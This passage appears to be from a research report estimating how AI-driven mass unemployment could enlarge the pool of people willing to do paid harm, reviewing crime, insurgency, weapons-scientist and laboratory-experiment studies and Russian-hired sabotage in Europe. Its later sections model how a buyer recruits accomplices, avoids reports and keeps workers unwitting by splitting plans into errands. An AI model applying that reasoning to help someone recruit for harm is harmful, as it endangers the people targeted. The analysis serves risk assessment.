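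The first was the Great Depression. Unemployment rose from about 3% in 1929 to about 25% in 1933. The murder rate also rose, from about 8 to nearly 10 per 100,000. By 1938 it had fallen below 7, although almost a fifth of the labour force was still out of work. The end of Prohibition in 1933 probably helped by removing much of the violent trade in illegal alcohol. Government relief may have helped too. Fishback, Johnson and Kantor, cited by Britto and colleagues, found that 10% more spending on relief reduced crime by 1.5%. Becker, writing in the 1960s, reported that major felonies per person appeared to have grown since the early thirties, even though mass unemployment had ended in that time.

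Unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% in the recession of 2008–09, yet violent crime and property crime each fell by about 5% in 2009, according to the FBI. Crime had been declining since the early 1990s, for reasons criminologists still debate, and the decline continued through the recession. Congress also extended unemployment benefits, to 99 weeks in some states, and people without work spend more time at home, which makes their homes harder to burgle.

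During the pandemic, unemployment jumped from 3.5% in February 2020 to nearly 15% in April, but over the year property crime fell by about 8% while murders rose by nearly 30%. Lockdowns kept people at home and closed shops, leaving thieves with fewer targets. For four months the federal government also added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, so many laid-off workers received more than they had earned. Common explanations for the rise in murders include a surge in gun sales, the disruption of schools and social services, and a breakdown in relations between police and the public after a Minneapolis officer killed George Floyd, none of which is mainly about people needing money.

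Turning the studies of individuals into a forecast for a whole country resolves part of the puzzle. The Brazilian results for economic crimes give a rough range for r. Job loss raised the yearly rate of prosecution for these crimes from 0.14% to 0.20%, so r would be at least 1.4. It could be higher, because r compares people who have no work with people who do, and many of the laid-off men soon found other work. The layoffs lowered the share of men in formal jobs by 20 percentage points on average. If all the extra crime came from that fifth of the men, r would be about 3, the value assumed so far.

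With r between 1.4 and 3, a rise in unemployment from 5% to 10% would increase economic crime by 2% to 9%. An increase near 2% would be almost impossible to see in a country where crime was already falling by several percent a year. In the hypothetical city, where the share of adults without work rises from 5% to 20%, the pool of willing people would grow by 6% to 27%.

Studies that compare regions usually find larger effects. Rege and colleagues cite two that put the increase in property crime at 4% to 6% for each extra percentage point of unemployment. At that rate, the 2008–09 recession should have raised property crime by 20% to 30%, and only very strong opposing forces could have hidden such a rise. A regional slump does affect more people than those who lose their jobs, because it also lowers wages and leaves school-leavers with few jobs to apply for. But regions differ in many other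 ways, and the estimates vary widely. *Relationship between job displacement and crime* (Bennett and Ouazad) cites the economist Steven Levitt's view that the economy can't explain how American crime rates moved in the 1990s.

The slumps are also a limited guide to mass unemployment caused by AI. Two of them were short, governments responded with large payments, and most people expected to work again. In Brazil, arrests jumped when the payments ended. A country where a fifth of adults had no prospect of a job and had run out of benefits would have few precedents apart from the early 1930s, when crime records were poor.

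### Ordinary crime and harm for hire

Most crimes are not committed for someone else who pays, which is the simplest of several reasons to be careful about using any of these figures to predict how many people would accept harmful work. A man who steals a car after losing his job finds his own opportunity and chooses his own victim, while a man who burns a warehouse for a stranger has to receive an offer, believe he will be paid, and accept that he doesn't know what the fire is for. Some people who would steal the car would refuse to burn the warehouse, but others might find the arson easier because somebody else did the planning.

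Theft also differs in what it pays, because a thief gets only what the goods are worth, often little, while someone paying for harmful work can raise the offer until somebody accepts. If buyers already pay far more than most willing people would ask, a layoff that lowers the minimum people would accept by a few hundred dollars makes little difference to those buyers. It matters more to a buyer who needs to hire many people on a small budget.

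Crime statistics also include many acts that nobody would pay for, such as drunk driving, drug possession and bar fights. When these increase after layoffs, they raise the total without adding to the supply of people for hire. Serious harm, by contrast, is so rare that even a large relative increase involves few people. Murder prosecutions rose by 32% among laid-off men in Brazil, but the study's data can't show whether anyone paid for a killing.

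The Brazilian, Norwegian and Danish estimates cover only men, and the main samples exclude those over 50 in Brazil and over 40 in Norway. None of the studies follows people who have never had a job. They also count only offenders whom the authorities identified, so someone who unknowingly runs a legal errand for a criminal would not appear in the figures.

Of the crimes in these studies, the drug trade is the closest to harm for hire, because it has employers, wages and vacancies. Khanna and colleagues draw on interviews with young men in Medellín, who described choosing between a gang and an ordinary job. Recruiters looked for men hanging around the neighbourhood without good work, befriended them and gave them a little money. The gangs paid their foot soldiers well above the national minimum wage. In places like Medellín and the parts of Mexico where factory job losses contributed to cartel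 violence, people who are laid off can find a criminal group nearby that is already hiring.

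## Does lack of work supply people to armed groups and weapons programmes?

Cartels, militias and rebel armies, like the gangs in Medellín, recruit people, give them orders and often pay them. *Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2009) reports that most aid meant to reduce political violence is based on the idea that young men with jobs are less likely to fight.

Economists call this the opportunity-cost account because people who fight give up other things, mainly wages. It applies Becker's model of crime to rebels.

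There are several rival explanations for why people fight. They may be angry at how the government treats them (grievance) or believe in a cause (ideology). Others are forced to fight, as in Uganda, where the Lord's Resistance Army abducted many of its fighters as children. Armed groups may also fight over things worth seizing, such as oil, tax revenue or a smuggling route, in which case violence could rise when the economy is doing well. Unemployment might also add to people's grievances, but it makes them cheaper to hire only under the opportunity-cost explanation.

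### Former fighters in Liberia

The most direct test of that account is *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (Blattman and Annan, 2016), a field experiment with former fighters in Liberia who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. A programme offered some of them farm training, counselling, and supplies to start farming with. Offers were made at random, so later differences between the two groups should be due to the programme.

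Fourteen months after it ended, the men who had accepted were doing more farm work, making more profit from it and spending fewer hours on illicit work. They were also less interested in fighting as mercenaries in a nearby war.

Some of the men never got their supplies and expected a cash payment later instead. They cut back on illicit and mercenary activities more than the other men did. A man waiting for money has a reason to stay at home and out of trouble until it arrives, much as a man with a job has wages to lose if he goes to prison. Training without capital seems to have done little.

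Blattman and Annan conclude that the supply of people for illicit and mercenary work responds even to small changes in what peaceful work pays. This strongly supports the claim that need lowers the pay people will accept for such work, though the evidence comes from an unusual group. These men had already been to war, and many laid-off clerks would presumably refuse mercenary work at any wage a recruiter would offer. The experiment also improved the prospects of poor men, and taking a job away from someone may not have the opposite effect. Men who express interest in a war also may not go to it.

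### Factory jobs and cartels in Mexico

Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, once the world's most powerful drug trafficker, said he entered the trade because his area had "no job opportunities". Dell, Feigenberg and Teshima (2018), in *The Violent Consequences of Trade-Induced Worker Displacement in Mexico*, tested whether this holds more generally. Mexican factories were losing American customers to Chinese competitors, so they scored 520 urban municipalities by how many of their jobs were in industries where Chinese exports to the United States were likely to grow, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo did with robots. This let them isolate job losses that local crime had not caused.

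Between 2007 and 2010, drug-related murders in these municipalities rose by an average of 15 a year per 100,000 people. A loss of factory jobs equal to about 5% of the local non-farm workforce added about 5 to that figure. This estimate is imprecise, and chance alone would produce one at least this large about one time in eleven. But Dell and colleagues also found that job losses led to more murders between 1998 and 2003, when Chinese competition affected mostly different towns and murder was falling nationally. That effect was smaller, about 1 per 100,000, but much more certain. The job losses of 2007–10 were also not correlated with earlier trends in violence going back to 1992.

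The effect of job losses on murder depended heavily on whether the drug trade was already present. In the roughly one quarter of municipalities that had no drug trade at the start, job losses had no effect on murder. Where a major cartel operated, the same loss of jobs added about 30 drug-related murders per 100,000 people, six times the average, though the margin of error was wide. The effect also appeared larger where those who lost their jobs were young men with little schooling.

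Dell and colleagues attribute this to cheaper labour for cartels. Cartels spend much of their money on labour, and their largest group of employees is lookouts, who watch for police and rivals. Lookouts have to know the neighbourhood and blend in, so a cartel can't easily bring them in from elsewhere. When factories close, local lookouts become cheaper to hire, which makes the smuggling route through the town more profitable, and cartels fight over it. Cocaine seizures rose in the same places with no sign that enforcement had changed, which suggests more cocaine was passing through.

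Most of the dead were traffickers killed by other traffickers. The murder figures therefore don't measure how many laid-off workers took jobs with a cartel, and a small fall in wages could have set off a large fight between cartels. Someone who takes a job as a lookout may also see it as standing on a corner with a phone, and doesn't have to be willing to kill anyone.

Research in countries with stronger institutions usually finds little connection between job prospects and violent crime. Mexico, by contrast, has large criminal employers, a weak safety net and little risk of punishment. At the peak of the drug wars, police solved about 20% of murders nationally and as few as 4% in the most violent states.

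### Coffee and oil in Colombia

A fall in wages and a rise in the value of what can be seized can both increase violence, and Colombia's civil war offers a way to tell them apart. Dube and Vargas (2008), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, start from a model in which armed groups live by stealing part of what everyone else produces. A person does better by fighting if

s × T / F > (1 − s) × w.

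Here T is the value of everything the area produces, s is the share that armed groups steal, F is the number of fighters who divide that share, and w is the wage for lawful work. The left side is a fighter's income, and the right side is what a worker keeps after the theft.

Suppose an area produces 1,000 units a year. Half goes to 50 workers as wages of 10 each, and half to the owners of oil wells and other capital. If 25 fighters steal a fifth of everything, each gets 8, and a worker also keeps 8, so nobody gains by switching. Then the price of coffee, which takes a lot of labour to grow, collapses. Wages drop to 6 and output to 800. A fighter now gets 6.4 and a worker keeps 4.8, so fighting pays better even though there is less to steal. If the price of oil rises instead, output might increase to 1,500 while wages stay at 10. A fighter then gets 12 and a worker still keeps 8, so fighting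 again pays better, because there is more to steal.

Dube and Vargas compared over 900 Colombian municipalities between 1988 and 2005, using world prices, which events in a single district could hardly affect. The price of coffee fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. In their 2013 paper, they estimate that this led to 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more attacks by right-wing paramilitaries and 14% more deaths in the average coffee-growing municipality, relative to places that grew none. In their 2008 draft, they had estimated these increases at only 4%, 7% and 6%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

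Wages and working hours also fell more in the coffee districts, as they must if the opportunity-cost account is right. Satellite images did not show farmers there switching to coca, the raw material of cocaine, which could also have drawn violence. Accounts of recruitment also suggest that money mattered. The paramilitaries reportedly paid regular wages above the legal minimum. Some former members of the FARC, the largest guerrilla group, said they had received no salary. But the group fed and clothed its members, and interviews with former fighters suggest that this could attract people in hard times.

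Oil had the opposite pattern to coffee. When the price of oil rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality increased by an extra 14%. Local governments were collecting more oil revenue, so armed groups had more to take. Violence also rose with the prices of coal and gold, but it fell when the prices of sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco rose, as it did with coffee.

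Hornung, Hidalgo and Selaya, in *NAFTA and Drug-Related Violence in Mexico*, found that Mexico's 1994 trade agreement with the United States and Canada raised drug-related murders by 27% along likely smuggling routes. Changes in lawful earnings did not explain the rise, but more profitable smuggling probably did. A surge in organised violence is therefore poor evidence that more people need money, unless larger profits can be ruled out as the cause.

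Even the coffee result may depend on which group is hiring. Nelson (2023) studied two Colombian rebel groups separately and argues that falling farm incomes led to more violence only by the strongest group in a conflict region. As with the cartels, poverty seems to matter most where a large group is already paying people to commit violence.

### Where recruits are not scarce

Berman and colleagues compared local unemployment surveys with military records of attacks on government and allied forces in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines, including almost 150,000 incidents in Iraq. After allowing for lasting differences between districts and for national trends, they found that higher unemployment went with fewer attacks in all three countries. This is the opposite of what we would expect if unemployment generally supplied fighters. The result for Afghanistan is weak by itself, but the same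 pattern is unlikely to appear in three separate wars by chance. Attacks that killed civilians had no clear relationship with unemployment.

According to Berman and colleagues, the opportunity-cost account tends to assume that rebels can't also hold a job, that rebellion takes little skill, and that armed groups are short of labour. All of these assumptions can be false. A man can work in a shop by day and plant a bomb at night. A group that already has enough bombers gains little from more applicants, and may instead be limited by the risk that a neighbour will tell the army where the bombs are.

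That risk may explain the result. Armies buy information, and poor people will sell it for less, so the same budget buys more tips when jobs are scarce. Alternatively, checkpoints and blast walls may prevent attacks and also keep people from getting to work. Insurgents in crowded districts killed civilians in a larger share of their attacks on troops when unemployment was high. This fits both explanations, because insurgents under pressure might rely on bombs with automatic triggers, which are less precise than those a person watches and sets off.

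The figures don't rule out that losing a job makes a man more willing to fight. Unemployment in these countries could change for many reasons, including the security measures themselves, whereas the Mexican and Colombian studies isolate changes caused by world markets. Berman and colleagues accept that unemployment may push some people towards violence, but conclude that other forces outweighed this effect in these wars.

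If the explanation about tips is right, it also applies to paid harm. People in need will accept less money to join a plan, but also less to inform on it. The police can therefore pay desperate recruits to inform on whoever hired them, at least if the police offer rewards and the recruits know something worth selling.

Terrorism fits the opportunity-cost account even less well. In *Education, Poverty and Terrorism*, Krueger and Malečková (2003) reviewed several kinds of evidence, mostly from the Middle East, and judged any link with poverty to be "indirect, complicated and probably quite weak". In a poll of 1,357 Palestinians in December 2001, 74% of the unemployed supported armed attacks on Israeli targets, compared with 81% of labourers, craftsmen and employees and 87% of merchants, farmers and professionals. People can hold such opinions without acting on them, but records of what people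 did show a similar pattern. In an earlier version of the paper (2002), they found that members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah were more likely than other people to live above the poverty line and to have attended secondary school. Israeli settlers who attacked Palestinians in the early 1980s came overwhelmingly from well-paid occupations.

Armed groups can choose among volunteers, so the people who carry out attacks may be quite different from the people who volunteer. A Hamas leader told Nasra Hassan, a United Nations relief worker who interviewed nearly 250 militants and their associates, that the group's biggest problem was the "hordes of young men" asking for suicide missions. The groups usually gave a bomber's family $3,000 to $5,000, but they generally turned away men who were their family's only earner, and a planner for Islamic Jihad described checking that a volunteer was committed.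 A recruit who mainly wants money is a risk to such a group. Someone who hires an arsonist to burn a warehouse may not care why the arsonist agreed, so the evidence on terrorism is a poor guide to that kind of hiring.

### Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

After the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of people who knew how to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons worked for institutes that could barely pay them. Salaries and research funding fell sharply, and people who had been kept behind closed borders could now leave. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to hostile states or terrorists. In 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, listed "economic hardship and low morale" among people with weapons knowledge as a particular concern.

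The American response began with the Nunn–Lugar legislation of 1991. According to the Stimson Center, its aims included helping to dismantle and secure weapons and finding "gainful employment" for thousands of former Soviet weapons scientists. The best-known programme for scientists was the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which funded civilian research and paired Russian laboratories with Western partners. Hollon's *From Russia, with Labs* describes the center's real role as a "risk manager" for weapons proliferation. In effect, Western governments were trying to keep up the scientists' reservation prices, the lowest pay they would accept for weapons work, by paying them to do other work.

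In the early 2000s, Deborah Ball of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, according to their memo *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. In a longer article on the survey, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber treat this difference as a test of whether Western assistance worked.

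The test has some weaknesses. Grants may have gone to scientists who already had Western contacts and little wish to move to North Korea, which would make the grants look more effective than they were. Answers to the main question are also hard to interpret. Scientists who said they would consider a job might not have taken it, and some may have been thinking of civilian research. Others might have been willing to go but not admitted it to an interviewer.

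Far fewer scientists are known to have gone than the survey might suggest, although the record is poor. Andrew Weber, a Pentagon adviser, estimated that about 300 former scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. But nobody knew how many had moved to countries suspected of seeking biological weapons, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. In the nuclear field, one of the few scientists named is Danilenko, who worked for three decades at a leading Soviet weapons institute. Reports in 2011 linked him to Iran's nuclear programme. He denied helping it and said his work at the institute had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, according to The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011).

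Counting emigrants also misses people who sold knowledge without leaving. Parrish and Robinson (2000) argued that the danger had increasingly shifted to training foreign specialists at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government shut down a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. A teacher on such a course could see the work as ordinary teaching, which is much easier to accept than a job in a foreign weapons laboratory.

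Nobody can say how many scientists would have gone abroad without the grants, because there was no similar group of weapons scientists without Western help to compare them with. Loyalty, family ties and fear of the security services must also have kept some at home. A weapons programme needs far fewer experts than an insurgency needs recruits, so defections too rare to show up in any statistics could still do great damage.

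At least one senior scientist tried to sell his skills. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the biological weapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoir that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. The following year he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a small republic within Russia. He reportedly got no reply.

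## How much do people differ in the harm they will do for pay?

Domaradskij's colleagues were short of money too, but there is no sign that most of them tried to sell what they knew. People in similar need can respond very differently to the same offer, so a harmful task has a distribution of reservation prices. Some people would do the task for little money, some would want a great deal, and some would refuse any sum.

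Economists have measured distributions like this in laboratories, though only for small sums and fairly small harms.

### Mice and money

In May 2012 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech ran an experiment in Bonn in which people could either save a mouse or take money and let the mouse die. The mice were healthy animals that laboratories no longer needed and would otherwise have killed, but participants learned this only afterwards.

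Deckers, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Homo Moralis*, reanalysed part of the data. In one version, 124 people chose between €10 and the life of the mouse. In another, 96 people said which sums they would accept from a list running from €2.50 to €50. The experimenters then picked one sum at random and carried out whatever the person had chosen for it. People couldn't raise the sum by pretending to be reluctant, so they had good reason to answer honestly. Across both versions, 44.5% would let the mouse die for €10 or less. But 27.1% of the people with the list refused even €50, according to an extract from the original paper on the web page *Markets Tempt*. That leaves more than a quarter whose price was above €10 but no more than €50.

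Falk and Szech also had a seller, who owned a mouse, bargain with a buyer over how to split €20. The mouse died if they agreed, and 72% of sellers would accept €10 or less. In a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers, 76% of sellers would, and the average price fell to €5.10, according to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013). Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values, although more than a fifth of the traders in each kind of market never made a deal.

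Breyer and Weimann (2014) disputed this conclusion in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*. They pointed out that 47.7% of the mice died when people traded in pairs, barely more than the 45.9% that died when people decided alone. They also objected that several things had changed at once, including how the price was set and how many people shared the decision. In their view, a fixed offer is closer to an ordinary market than haggling is. If so, the 45.9% figure is more useful for paid harm, since a stranger who posts a job at a set price is also making a fixed offer.

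Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, reproduced the gap between people who traded and people who decided alone, but attributed it to repetition. The traders had played ten rounds, while the people deciding alone had chosen only once. A buyer might therefore persuade some people just by asking them again.

These experiments also come closest to measuring relative willingness (r) in a laboratory, because the researchers asked participants about their income. Participants in the mouse experiment, mostly students, had an average of €350 a month left after rent. Those with less were no more willing to let the mouse die. Participants with an extra €238 a month were 1.5 percentage points more likely to agree, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

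In *Where to look for the morals in markets?*, Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2019) had 640 students trade with one another. In half of the markets, each trade cancelled a donation that would have paid for 100 doses of measles vaccine. Again, income made no detectable difference to how often people traded when trading did harm. Both results suggest an r close to 1, but they are weak evidence about mass unemployment, because a student with little spending money is in a very different position from a parent who has lost a salary, and €10 wouldn't solve the parent's problem.

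### Who takes harmful jobs

A harmful job usually involves doing harm repeatedly and in view of other people, which may put off some who would accept a single private offer. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, studied immoral work using Swiss wage data and laboratory labour markets. They asked people to rate how immoral various industries were and compared the ratings with pay. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7% to 15% more per hour, after accounting for workers' age, experience and several other characteristics. But weapons makers and moneylenders may pay well for reasons unrelated to morality.

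The laboratory markets avoided this problem by changing only the harm and keeping the effort the same. In the first study, 240 people competed for jobs writing advice to a client, who would choose one of ten options. Workers in the harmless version recommended a good option, while those in the harmful version had to recommend the only bad one, which left the client with nothing and cancelled a donation for a child's malaria treatment.

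Before the market opened, all participants played a game in which they could lie for money at someone else's expense, and 27.5% did. In the harmful markets, those who had lied asked for work 91% of the time, compared with 62% for everyone else. Participants could demand up to 50 francs (about $50) in each of the 15 rounds, but 21.5% of those who hadn't lied never asked for work, compared with 4.3% of those who had.

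Because so many people refused the harmful job, it paid an average of 2.58 francs more than the harmless job, where pay settled near 2.90 francs. The gap grew over time, even though the people who refused could see what the others earned.

The second study had 354 participants, of whom 210 could compete only for neutral or socially useful work. The other 144 could compete for work that spread a false statement about gun deaths and moved donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association. Few participants considered this work ethical. Refusing the job did not reduce the harm, because computer-controlled workers would fill any empty job, but anyone who took it could give up a little pay to reduce the harm. People who cared only about results should therefore have wanted the job, yet those who had been honest in an earlier lying game asked for it less often than the liars (79%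 of the time compared with 97%). One participant gave up the chance to earn anything rather than take part, knowing that this would not change the donations.

Someone trying to hire people to do harm can attract applicants by paying more, and the first to apply tend to have few scruples. But the people hired for the harmful job in the second study paid to reduce the harm about a third of the time, so an employer who can't watch the work may get less damage than they paid for. The results also suggest that a history of dishonesty predicts willingness better than a low income does, and many people who lose their jobs to automation will have no such history.

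### "Someone else would do it anyway"

A large number of applicants could weaken people's scruples by making it easier to believe that refusing won't prevent the harm. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested this in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* by putting 128 people into groups of eight and assigning eight mice to each group. Anyone who agreed to the killing received €10, but all eight mice died if at least one person agreed. All the mice died in every group, and 58.6% of the people in groups agreed, compared with 46.0% of those who decided alone about one mouse.

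Their explanation can be put in terms of reservation prices. Suppose a person would need a sum m to make up for the guilt of causing the deaths, and believes there is a probability b that refusing would prevent them. If the person cares only about results, they will accept any sum of at least

b × m.

Someone who would want €50 if the decision were theirs alone would accept €10 if they thought refusing had only a 20% chance of saving the mice. Given the experiment's acceptance rate, the chance that the other seven people in a group would all refuse was about 0.2%, but a quarter of participants put it above 35%. Falk and colleagues predict that with more experience, almost everyone who thinks only about results would accept. They estimate that 13.6% of people would refuse no matter how little difference refusing made.

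The same logic could help someone looking for an accomplice. Falk and colleagues give the example of a citizen who wants to bribe an official and can approach several officials. The citizen needs only one of them to agree, and an official who suspects that a colleague will take the bribe has less reason to refuse it.

The effect can be much larger than it was with the mice. In Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman's *Morals in multi-unit markets* (2020), each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccine. In the market where traders could easily replace one another, 83% tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing. In the two markets where one person's refusal could reduce the number of trades, 16% and 32% did. Participants judged the trades about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so those who traded had not simply persuaded themselves that trading was acceptable.

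Social disapproval may limit how far people use the excuse that someone else would do the harm anyway. In a 2017 draft of *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Bartling and Özdemir reported that people did not use this excuse when a social norm condemned the act. In the published version (2023), they wrote only that the data were consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. Nearly everyone condemns setting fire to an occupied building, so the excuse may not persuade many people to do it. Far fewer people have a firm view on renting a storage unit for a stranger, so the excuse may persuade more of them.

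### From the laboratory to serious crime

These results don't mean that 45% of people would commit a crime for €10, because the participants were doing something legal that a university had approved, and they risked no punishment. Most people presumably also care less about a mouse, or a cancelled donation, than about a person they might injure.

The small sums create an error in the other direction. People who "never" accepted in the mouse experiment turned down €50, but some of them might have accepted €5,000. Experimenters could offer more, but no ethics committee would approve a test of whether people will burn down a warehouse for pay.

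Some evidence suggests that behaviour in the laboratory is related to choices outside it. Schneider and colleagues found that people who lied for money in their first study were also more willing to work for companies and industries that others considered immoral. But the jobs were lawful, and participants only said in a survey what they would do.

The biggest difficulty is that people willing to commit serious crimes for pay are too rare to study this way. If one adult in a thousand would commit arson for a certain sum, a city of a million adults would have a thousand such people, but an experiment with 124 participants would have an 88% chance of including none. These experiments are good evidence that people differ widely and that some turn down easy money, but they can't show how many people would do serious harm or how much they would charge.

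### How much unemployment enlarges the pool

Since the share of willing people is unknown, it helps that the growth of the willing pool doesn't depend on it. In the formula for the pool, p is the share of people with work who would accept a task, and u is the share of adults without work:

willing share = p × (1 + u(r − 1)).

When u rises, p stays the same, so it cancels out of the comparison. The table shows a city of a million adults where the share without work rises from 5% to 20% and p is 1%.

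| Relative willingness (r) | Willing people at 5% without work | Willing people at 20% without work | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23 | 10,115 | 10,460 | 3% |
| 5 | 12,000 | 18,000 | 50% |
| 20 | 19,500 | 48,000 | 146% |

The value of 1.23 comes from the 23% rise in prosecutions among laid-off Brazilian men, a crude proxy because it covers all kinds of crime. The values of 5 and 20 are illustrative. Even if r were infinite, so that only people without work accepted, the pool could at most quadruple, because the number of people without work quadruples.

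A layoff lowers a person's reservation price, but how much this raises r depends on how many people were already close to accepting. Suppose a layoff lowers everyone's price for a task by $270, and a buyer offers $500. Of every 10,000 people with work, ten would accept. If another 40 have a price between $500 and $770, then 50 of every 10,000 people without work would accept, and r is 5. If only two people are in that range, 12 would accept, and r is 1.2.

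So r is probably highest for tasks that strike many people as slightly wrong, such as delivering a parcel without asking what is in it. Guilt is a small part of the price people ask for such a task, and lost wages may be a large part. For an attack on a person, guilt and fear of prison probably make up nearly the whole price. Few people are then close to accepting, so lowering their price by a few hundred dollars would recruit hardly anyone. Someone about to lose their home may be an exception, because the need for cash could lower their price by much more.

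The ratio r also has an upper limit for tasks that many people would do anyway. If 45% of people with work would accept, r can't be much more than 2, because at most 100% of people without work can accept.

People who lose their jobs to automation may also differ from those who are out of work today. When jobs are plentiful, the unemployed include some people employers avoid because of a criminal record, an addiction or a history of trouble at work. These people may be more willing than average to accept harmful work for reasons that have little to do with losing a wage. A bookkeeper whose whole department closes is more likely to have savings, a clean record and hopes of another office job, which are all reasons to refuse. If r is 5 for the 5% who are already out of work but only 2 for the 15% who join them, the willing pool grows by 12.5%, compared with 50% if r is 5 for both groups.

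That advantage may not last, because savings run out and a clean record matters less to someone who no longer expects an employer to ask about it. If the slump goes on for years, r for displaced workers could rise well above its level in the first months. Some would also have skills that most of today's unemployed lack, such as bookkeeping or programming.

The formula leaves out the effect of mass unemployment on people who still have jobs. It could cut their pay, make them fear for their future, or persuade them that someone else would accept the offer if they didn't. Each of these could raise p. If p rose from 1% to 1.2%, the willing pool would grow by a further 20%, whatever the value of r.

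### More applicants, lower prices

If more people become willing to do harmful work, a buyer may gain more from the lower price of their labour than from the larger choice of people. In 1776, Adam Smith described this effect on pay in a passage that Schneider and colleagues quote. He thought opera singers and dancers earned "exorbitant" pay because the public looked down on their work. If that prejudice faded, more people would apply and "the competition would quickly reduce the price of their labour".

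Smith was thinking of a change in morals, but greater need could have a similar effect. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment, a buyer and a seller split €21.40 whenever they made a deal. With six sellers and four buyers, the price fell by about 50 cents a round when trade was harmless, and by about half as much when it cancelled a vaccine donation. With six buyers and four sellers, prices rose. The mouse market also had more sellers than buyers, so Sutter and colleagues doubt that its falling prices were a sign of declining morals. Prices stayed closer to an even split when some people on the crowded side refused to trade. In a market for harmful work, people who refuse on moral grounds may therefore keep pay higher for those who accept.

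If willing people's prices are spread evenly between $200 and $1,200, for example, the cheapest of four candidates will want $400 on average, and the cheapest of nine will want $300. But to save that $100, a buyer has to get offers from all nine and compare them. An employer can do this openly, whereas someone hiring for a crime takes a risk with every person they contact.

### People who report the offer

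Some of the people who would never do the task will also tell the police about it. Suppose that each person a buyer approaches has a 5% chance of reporting the offer, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report among n people is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If each person offered the job had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 40% for 10 people and 92% for 50. The 5% is only an assumption, and people's decisions may not be independent. In a neighbourhood that distrusts the police, perhaps nobody would report anything. One report also won't necessarily stop a buyer who is abroad and using a false name, although it could lead to an undercover officer applying for the job.

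The buyer's real problem is to find someone willing before anyone talks. If each person accepts with probability a and reports with probability t, the chance that an acceptance comes before a report is

a / (a + t).

In the city of a million adults, with r at 3, increasing the share without work from 5% to 20% raises the willing share from 1.1% to 1.4%. If t is 5%, the buyer's chance of success rises only from 18% to 22%, but with r at 20 it rises from 28% to 49%. Unemployment could also change t, for instance by making a reward for informing more tempting.

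Buyers could reduce the risk by approaching only people who are likely to agree, if they could recognise them. In the mouse experiment, men agreed more often than women (62% compared with 45%), and only children more often than people with siblings (69% compared with 50%). But the traits in Deckers and colleagues' main analysis, which included intelligence and religiousness, and the design of the experiment together explained only about 18% of the variation in who agreed. A buyer who relied on traits like these would still approach many people who would refuse. Known criminals are a safer choice, but a buyer who can reach enough of them has less need for displaced workers.

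### Workers who don't know

Moral differences among workers protect people from harmful work only if the workers can see the harm. In Schneider and colleagues' first study, people with the harmless job turned down the chance to ask for work only 3 times out of 1,080. That job involved filling in the same form as the harmful one, so a buyer who could pass off the harmful job as harmless could have chosen from almost everyone. The clients in that study, like unwitting workers, didn't know which options were harmful, and they followed the advice they received 84% of the time.

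Neither the willing-pool formula nor the reporting calculation works well for unwitting workers, because their scruples don't affect whether they accept the task. Hundreds of times more people could be available for a task when its purpose is hidden than when it is disclosed. Unwitting workers also see nothing to report, so t is close to zero until someone becomes suspicious.

Many people may be unsure whether their work does harm. Ziegler and colleagues cite another experiment by Falk and Szech in which almost a third of participants paid to make it less certain that their own choice had caused a bad outcome. A buyer who divides a harmful plan into small errands gives every worker that uncertainty for free.

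## Who already does paid sabotage and violence for strangers?

According to European governments, Russia's intelligence services have been offering strangers money for arson and other sabotage since 2022. Moscow denies it.

On the night of 20 March 2024, three people in their twenties drove to an industrial estate in east London, set fire to a warehouse and filmed the blaze. One of the units held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. The video reached Dylan Earl, a young man who led the group and was in touch with the Russian paramilitary organisation Wagner through Telegram. British investigators concluded that the three did not know they were working for Russia (Sahuquillo, 2026, *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen*). They did know they were committing arson, so they were only partly unwitting.

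### Disposable agents in Europe

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, and the think tank GLOBSEC keep a dataset of attacks and plots in Europe that they attribute to Russia. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, ranging from graffiti to bombings and assassination plots. About 95% of the 172 participants it describes were ordinary citizens with no formal tie to Russian intelligence, and their main motive was money.

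Russia began to rely on such people after European governments expelled around half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. The risk firm Dragonfly calculates that Russian officers carried out 64% of incidents before 2022 but fewer than one in ten since 2024 (reported in Cole, 2026, *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*). The Moscow Times (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, says that the Russian services handed recruitment to former Wagner recruiters, who had previously signed up soldiers in poor Russian regions. They look for people who are short of money, including criminals, migrants and the unemployed. The Russian services therefore seem to believe that people in need are easier to hire.

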